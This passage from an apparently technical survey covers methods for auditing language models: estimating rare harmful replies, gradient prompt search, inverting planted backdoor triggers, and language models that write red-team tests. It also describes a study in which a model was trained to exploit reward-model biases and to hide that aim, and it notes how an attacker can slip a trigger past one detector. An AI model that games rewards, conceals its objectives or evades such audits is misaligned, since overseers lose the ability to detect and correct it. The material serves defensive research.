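ARCA and the estimates above all assume greedy decoding, but a chat service usually samples its replies at random, so a prompt with a good greedy reply can still sometimes produce a bad one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained open models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully under greedy decoding, but when it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For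 Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Some of this increase could come from errors by the automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests that drew only harmless replies would still have at least one flagged in 10,000 tries. The figures for Olmo and Phi-4 (27.1%) suggest a lower error rate, at least on their replies, but people would need to read the flagged replies to know how many were actually harmful.

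Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the replies to avoid drawing 10,000 of them each time. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from this altered version, and weight each reply by how probable the original model makes it. Their estimates match brute-force estimates but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that another wording is safe.

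*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an altered model. A program writes many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to turn out bad. It copies replies in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If one unfinished reply with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.001. Once the replies are finished, the program adds up the weights of the bad ones to estimate the probability of a bad reply. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but poor grouping makes it less precise. If no reply turns out bad, the estimate is again zero.

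### What an auditor can report

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting a failed attack together with the search that produced it, rather than as evidence of robustness. For a prompt search, that means naming the method, the objective and its threshold, the lengths of prompt and output, any fixed tokens, the decoding rule, the number of restarts and the total model runs. An auditor can then support the claim that 200 ARCA runs under greedy decoding found no French prompt of up to eight tokens with an English reply, but not the broader claim that the model has no such prompt.

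A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that no such prompt exists if the search has a high pass rate on tests with known answers. To measure the pass rate for a fixed output, the auditor can run a million random prompts in the same chat format, record the rare outputs, and check whether the search finds prompts that produce them. For a joint search over prompts and outputs, the auditor can use brute force to collect prompts that meet the objective for some mild behaviour, then check whether the search finds any pair that scores as well. The auditor can also train a copy of the model to misbehave on a planted trigger and check whether the search finds it. Each test should compare the search with random sampling that uses the same number of runs.

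The tests should cover the whole search procedure, including restarts. If one run passes 11% of the tests, ten independent runs would together pass 69%, but only if every test is equally hard. In practice some solutions are hard for every run, so the true figure will be lower. A small number of tests also leaves the pass rate uncertain. A search that passes 18 out of 20 has an estimated pass rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%.

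If the auditor has also tested n independent, randomly sampled prompts without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 65,536 prompts, that is roughly one in 22,000. This limit holds for prompts from the same mix and, if the model samples its replies, for the same sampling settings. A failed gradient search gives no such limit, because it doesn't draw its prompts from any mix that users would produce. Its pass rate on the test cases applies to failures that are about as hard to find as those cases, and the auditor has to argue separately that the failure in question is that hard to find.

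## Gradient search beside other ways of auditing current models

Some failures are put into a model deliberately. An attacker who slips altered examples into the training data can teach a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears, and then give a reply the attacker has chosen. The phrase is a planted trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. In a typical experiment, adding the trigger "Tell me seriously." to a hostile film review makes the model label the review positive.

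An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the reply it produces. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token phrases, which is too many to test one by one.

### Finding planted triggers with HotFlip's estimate

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for backdoors in pre-trained models that other people download and adapt to their own tasks. Because the attacker can't know those tasks or target a particular label, the trigger moves the model's vector for the whole text to a fixed point. Any classifier a user later builds on that vector is affected by the trigger too.

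This changes the model's text vectors in a recognisable way. In a clean version of BERT, texts had almost the same vectors with and without an inserted trigger word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. In a backdoored version the similarity was 0.08, and different texts containing the trigger had a similarity of 0.99 with each other.

Patronus uses the mark as its objective. It searches for eight triggers at once, minimizing a loss that is low when texts sharing a trigger have similar vectors and those vectors are far from the vectors of clean texts and of texts with other triggers. HotFlip's linear estimate ranks the replacements for each trigger, and a beam search keeps the best combinations. Patronus then runs the model to check each trigger, and accepts it only if both similarities pass fixed limits. It excludes the triggers it has found and searches again. As with ARCA, the auditor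 can describe a kind of failure without giving an example.

Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on 436 backdoored models, and it missed only one. It raised no false alarms on 15 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. Finding every trigger was harder than finding one. After five rounds, the search had found at least 98.9% of the token-level triggers under each attack, but only 77–86% of the triggers that were whole words split into several tokens. Only about half of the triggers it flagged had been planted. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to side effects of planting several triggers together.

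These results are good for a method built on an estimate from 2017, but the setting is favourable. Most of the models are relatives of BERT, which people use to classify text rather than write it. The largest, GPT-Neo, has 1.3 billion parameters and can write text, but it too served as a classifier here. The mark is also specific to this kind of attack, so an auditor looking for a phrase that makes a chat model write insecure code would need a different objective.

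### Trying every token instead

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for triggers without using the gradient. Their program tests every allowed token as a one-token trigger and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every other allowed token, in every order, and again keeps the best 20. It stops at three-token triggers. A candidate scores well for a label if it makes the model confidently choose that label for texts whose correct label is different.

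Unfortunately, ordinary words score well too. "Magnificent" makes a hostile review look more positive to a perfectly sound model. The program therefore penalises candidates that resemble ordinary texts with the suspected label inside the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, refined the penalty, and their program looks for the trigger z with the lowest value of

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

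M(z) is the probability of the correct label minus that of the suspected label, averaged over clean texts with z added. C(z) is the average cosine similarity, in the model's internal activity, between the direction in which z moves a text and the direction from texts with other labels to genuine texts with the suspected label. In a small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously.", ranking by M alone put "Effective" first and "seriously" 830th. With C as a penalty, "seriously" came second and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

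The 2025 experiment involved only ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a model with about 80 million parameters. The scores separated the five poisoned copies from the five clean ones, although the researchers had not fixed a threshold in advance. The 2026 experiments used models as large as Qwen3-4B, which sorted questions into seven topics. Across four kinds of attack, the program identified 38 of 40 poisoned models and the right label for each, and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models.

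*CSO-LLM* also includes a direct comparison with gradient-guided searches. It counts how many of the planted tokens each method recovered from the poisoned Qwen3-4B models:

| Search | Uses a gradient | "Tell me seriously" (60 tokens) | "mb" (20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, with the penalty | no | 55 | 20 |
| Every token, without the penalty | no | 13 | 20 |
| Universal triggers (Wallace and colleagues) | yes | 8 | 12 |
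| GBDA | yes | 0 | 0 |

On the longer trigger, most of the gap comes from the penalty, since the same search without it recovered only 13 tokens. Nobody ran the universal-trigger search with the penalty, so the comparison mostly shows that a good objective matters more than the search method, rather than that gradients failed.

The exhaustive search is also slow. For three tokens, it goes through the vocabulary 101 times per label, or nearly six million candidates for Qwen's 58,000 English tokens. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it took 1,400 minutes per model, compared with 75 for the universal-trigger search. A faster version by Li, Yang and colleagues adjusts embeddings by gradient descent and takes 20 minutes. It identified 35 of the 40 poisoned Qwen3-4B models and wrongly flagged two of the ten clean ones, but it can't recover the trigger. A HotFlip-style shortlist with exact rescoring and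 the same penalty looks like the obvious compromise.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can exploit it. When the researchers planted "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger for the positive label, both versions missed all ten poisoned models. But other words of praise, such as "outstanding", also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, so ordinary testing would have a better chance of exposing it.

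### Asking a language model to guess the trigger

A trigger can be a sentence structure or a style, such as that of the Bible, as well as a fixed phrase. A search over a few token positions can't represent a structure or a style. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to propose the trigger in words.

Unlike the other methods, theirs needs the poisoned training data. It first identifies the suspicious label from how the classifier's confidence changes early in training. Llama then reads examples with that label and describes anything odd about them, such as a stray "cf" that keeps appearing in film reviews. Llama adds the suspected pattern to texts with other labels, receives the classifier's losses on them, and revises its description. The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but only Llama's prompt changes, not its weights.

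Zhang, Gao and colleagues measured how well they could remove a backdoor but gave no detection rates. They retrained the classifier, a BERT model with about 110 million parameters, on correctly labelled texts that contained the suspected trigger. The attacks' average success rate fell from 93% to 14%, and accuracy on clean text fell from 92% to 89%. For the Bible style, the success rate fell to between 11% and 25%, depending on the dataset. Removing one sentence-structure trigger lowered accuracy on clean film reviews to 70%. In the main tests, the attackers had altered a fifth of the training data, which gives Llama far more examples to learn from than a careful attacker would leave.

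All of these results concern classifiers. If a classifier has seven labels, the program can test each one as a suspect output, but a model that writes freely has no such list. Li, Yang and colleagues call this case the most challenging version of the problem and leave it for future work.

### Prompts that people can read

A planted trigger can matter even if it is nonsense, because the attacker knows it. When looking for failures that nobody planted, an auditor usually wants prompts that a user might write, which an unconstrained search rarely finds.

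A search is very unlikely to end on ordinary text unless the objective rewards it, because ordinary text is a tiny fraction of all possible strings. Thompson and colleagues measured a typical perplexity of 40 for 12 tokens of ordinary text, which is equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely tokens at each position. That gives roughly 40¹², or 2 × 10¹⁹, ordinary texts of this length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ strings of 12 tokens, so only about one in 10³⁷ is ordinary text.

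ARCA's optional perplexity term does this at an exchange rate that the auditor has to set beforehand. Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues used for their "dog" prompts, tries several rates in one run. Its main purpose is to find prompts that excite an internal feature, such as a single neuron. If f(t) is the strength of the feature on prompt t and H(t) is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, EPO maximises

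f(t) − λH(t)

for eight values of λ at once. In each round it takes gradients for its eight current prompts, makes 32 copies of each with one token swapped, and runs the model on all 256. For each λ it then keeps the copy with the highest score. Because such searches often get stuck, every 30 rounds it throws away all the prompts but one and builds up a new set from that. A run of 300 rounds makes about 77,000 candidates and takes around 200 seconds on one graphics processor. The auditor ends up with a range of prompts, from fluent ones with a weak effect to garbled ones with a strong effect, and can choose afterwards.

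One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to phrases that introduce an example. The strongest prompt EPO found for it was garbled, with a perplexity of about 3,500, and produced an activation of 10.2. A more readable prompt, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", had a perplexity of about 32 and produced an activation of 7.3, a little over a quarter lower. The odd prompts showed that the neuron also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to doubled phrases like "ie example", which are so rare in real text that a search through existing documents would probably miss them. But across 60 random starts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

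If the prompt has to be fluent, searching existing text may work just as well. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of Pythia's training text, using 50 random directions in the model's internal activity at each of seven layers. EPO found much stronger prompts when fluency didn't count, but the scan did slightly better when prompts had to be about as fluent as ordinary text. A scan also takes about as much compute for thousands of features as for one, whereas EPO needs a separate run for each.

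ADAPT, the hybrid method that mixes gradient-guided swaps with the model's own predictions, introduces its fluency penalty gradually. The weight at step t is

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid)))

so it is small at first, rises fastest at step t_mid, and then levels off near λ_max. The search can look for a strong effect first and tidy up the text later. In the comparison on Gemma 2 2B's latents, ADAPT found a stronger prompt than EPO 79% of the time. A run took about 80 seconds.

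When Cardoso and colleagues had people rate the clarity of the prompts, ADAPT's scored significantly higher than GCG's. The penalty may explain little of this difference, since it hadn't helped GCG. Prompts with a stronger effect tended to get higher ratings; for GCG, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.65. A prompt that contains the right word is informative even if the rest is nonsense. GCG made no attempt at fluency, but its prompts that produced higher activation than every known example from real text were mostly easy to interpret.

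For an auditor who needs a whole readable sentence, *ContextBench* (2025) describes a possible way to repair the search's output. The method keeps the tokens that matter most and has a second language model replace the others with more natural ones. The second model is a diffusion model, so it can fill gaps in the middle of a text.

### Language models that write the tests

A more direct way to get readable prompts is to have a language model write them, which requires no gradient from the model under test. Ethan Perez and colleagues started this line of work in 2022 with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote test questions, the model under test answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers.

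Li and colleagues describe behaviours by written questions and train a model, which they call an investigator, to find prompts that produce those behaviours. It is easy to get a reply from a prompt but hard to work back from a reply to a prompt, so they first ran Llama-3.1 8B on a large number of prompts, up to a million in one experiment, and recorded the replies. They then trained another copy of Llama to predict each prompt from its reply. In a further stage, the investigator proposed several prompts for each target reply, and they trained it to favour the ones that made the reply more probable.

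If the auditor has only a description of the behaviour, one model writes a reply that fits the description, and another writes a prompt meant to produce that reply. This is close to ARCA's idea, because the search can choose whichever bad reply is easiest to get. Training a single model to write the prompt directly from the description worked significantly worse.

In one test, the investigator had to make Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct support common misconceptions. With 25 prompts per misconception, it succeeded 85% of the time. The reversed training pairs alone reached 82%. Some of the successes are questionable. For the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a passage of first-person horror and Llama continued the story, which is not a factual error. The judge that counted the successes was also Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct, so it may miss some of the target's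 errors.

Evidence on how these methods compare with gradient search is limited. Li and colleagues report that their investigator made Llama-3.1 8B write specified harmful sentences 98.8% of the time, compared with 57% for GCG. But the GCG figure comes from an earlier paper that attacked Llama 2 and used different test items, and Li and colleagues say the numbers aren't directly comparable.

Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG directly with BEAST, though on latents rather than bad replies. BEAST builds up a prompt from the model's own next-token predictions and keeps the versions that score best. GCG outperformed BEAST on 56% of the latents. It did better in the early layers, while BEAST had a slight advantage in the last ones. ADAPT, which combines the two approaches, beat both, so GCG and BEAST seem to fail on different cases.

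Other tools use instructions instead of training. From only a short description of a behaviour, BLOOM has an auditor model invent scenarios, play the user in a conversation with the target model, and score the transcript. A single pass often misses rare behaviours, because the auditor model doesn't learn from its failures. BLOOM-WILT, from 2026, adds a search on both sides of the conversation. The auditor model uses earlier transcripts and their scores to revise its strategy. To sample the target's replies, the program compares the target's normal next-token probabilities with those it has when told to show the behaviour, and favours tokens that are likely under both. It excludes tokens that the target would hardly ever write on its own.

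With the same amount of compute, BLOOM-WILT scored higher than plain BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours. One of the behaviours, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, was a harmless control. The models were small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The tests included several rival methods, but none that used gradients, so they don't show how BLOOM-WILT compares with gradient search. Because the sampling is tilted, a transcript shows something the model could plausibly write, but not how often it would do so. An auditor can check how often by replaying the same user messages and sampling the replies normally.

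*AuditBench* (2026) gives the auditor model a set of tools and lets it decide how to use them. The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can write the beginning of the target's reply, or have the target write the user's side of the conversation. With access to the weights, it can also read or alter the target's internal activity. *AuditBench* runs the auditor 16 times for each target and set of tools to get reliable estimates.

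### The search for a hidden objective

The audits described so far all start from some idea of the failure. In 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reported an experiment in which the auditors had no such idea. One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden flaw, and four other teams tried to find it.

The flaw involved reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these biases were real and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then began to exploit others too, which suggests it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

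Three of the four teams found the answer. They interviewed the model, wrote the start of its replies to make it reveal more, searched its training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into latents. The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which latents became active, and traced them to the training documents about the biases. Searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence later worked equally well. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

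Anthropic doesn't list gradient-guided prompt search among the tactics, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done. It probably wouldn't have helped at the start, because nobody can write a score for "has some hidden objective". Once a team had noticed chocolate in a sushi recipe, it could have searched for more prompts with the same effect, but more examples wouldn't have explained why the model added chocolate. A search in the style of EPO or ADAPT might have been more useful later, to find the conversations that most strongly activate a latent about reward-model biases.

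Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. The test was also easier than a real audit because a small set of documents explained everything that was wrong with the model, which an auditor can't count on. Training had also left the secret easy to elicit, as 2.4% of the texts the model wrote from an empty prompt revealed information about the biases.

### Choosing an approach

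| Approach | Access needed | Cost per behaviour | Prompts | What the auditor has to specify | Several turns or tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, ARCA | Weights and gradients | A new search each time | Mostly gibberish | An output or a score | Poor fit |
| EPO, ADAPT | Weights and gradients | One to four minutes for a feature in a model of 2 to 12 billion parameters | Partly readable | A feature or score with a gradient | Poor fit |
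| Trained investigator | Replies and their probabilities | High at first, then very low | Readable | A reply or a written question | Single prompts in Li and colleagues' version |
| BLOOM-WILT | Replies and next-token probabilities | Many conversations | Readable | A short description | Several turns |
| Open investigation with many tools | As much as possible, including training data | Hours or days of work | Varies | Nothing | Yes |

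Limited access to a model rules out some methods. A customer who sees only the model's replies can use plain BLOOM or write prompts by hand, but can't directly run any of the methods in the first four rows. A developer can run them all, so their choice usually depends mainly on what kind of failure they want to find.

Gradient search is strongest when the auditor can specify the bad output exactly and wants to know whether any input produces it. Suppose a model must never reveal a password in its instructions. The auditor knows the password, a nonsense string that extracts it is a real problem, and an attacker may well be willing to search for one. A language model asked to write test prompts would try sensible requests and might never try such a string.

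A language model that writes prompts is a better starting point than gradient search for finding failures that ordinary users might meet. Its prompts are readable, and the auditor can describe the target behaviour in words. But it tries only the kinds of prompts it is likely to generate. A search for fluent prompts, such as EPO, lies between the two methods. It is most useful when the auditor already has a suspicious latent but no good collection of text to search for examples.

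Training an investigator pays off when there are many behaviours to test. If the training costs C, each behaviour then costs c, and a gradient search costs g per behaviour, the investigator is cheaper once the number of behaviours exceeds

C / (g − c)

If training an investigator takes 100 hours on a graphics processor, and it then takes one minute per behaviour while a search takes 15, the investigator takes less total time after about 430 behaviours. These figures are invented, and the comparison is fair only if both methods find failures equally often. A company that tests each new version of its model against thousands of written rules would soon pass that number, provided that the investigator still works on the new version, but someone with one specific worry would not.

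Failures that develop over several turns are the hardest for gradient search. If the program changes a word in the user's first message, the model may reply differently, and then the rest of the recorded conversation no longer makes sense. The program could treat the model's earlier replies as part of the output and search over them too, as ARCA does with a single reply, but it would have to handle hundreds or thousands of tokens instead of three. Tool calls are another obstacle because a web search or a database query gives no gradient. An auditor can get around these problems by freezing a conversation just before the failure and searching over only the latest message or tool result. This tests only whether some text at that point could make the model fail, but that is still important to know for an agent that reads web pages written by strangers.

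The approaches can also be combined. An auditor model can find a conversation in which the target almost fails, and a gradient search can then look for the few tokens that make it fail. Alternatively, GCG or ARCA can first find a garbled prompt, and a language model can quickly rewrite it as many normal sentences, which gives the auditor more chances to find a version that users might type.
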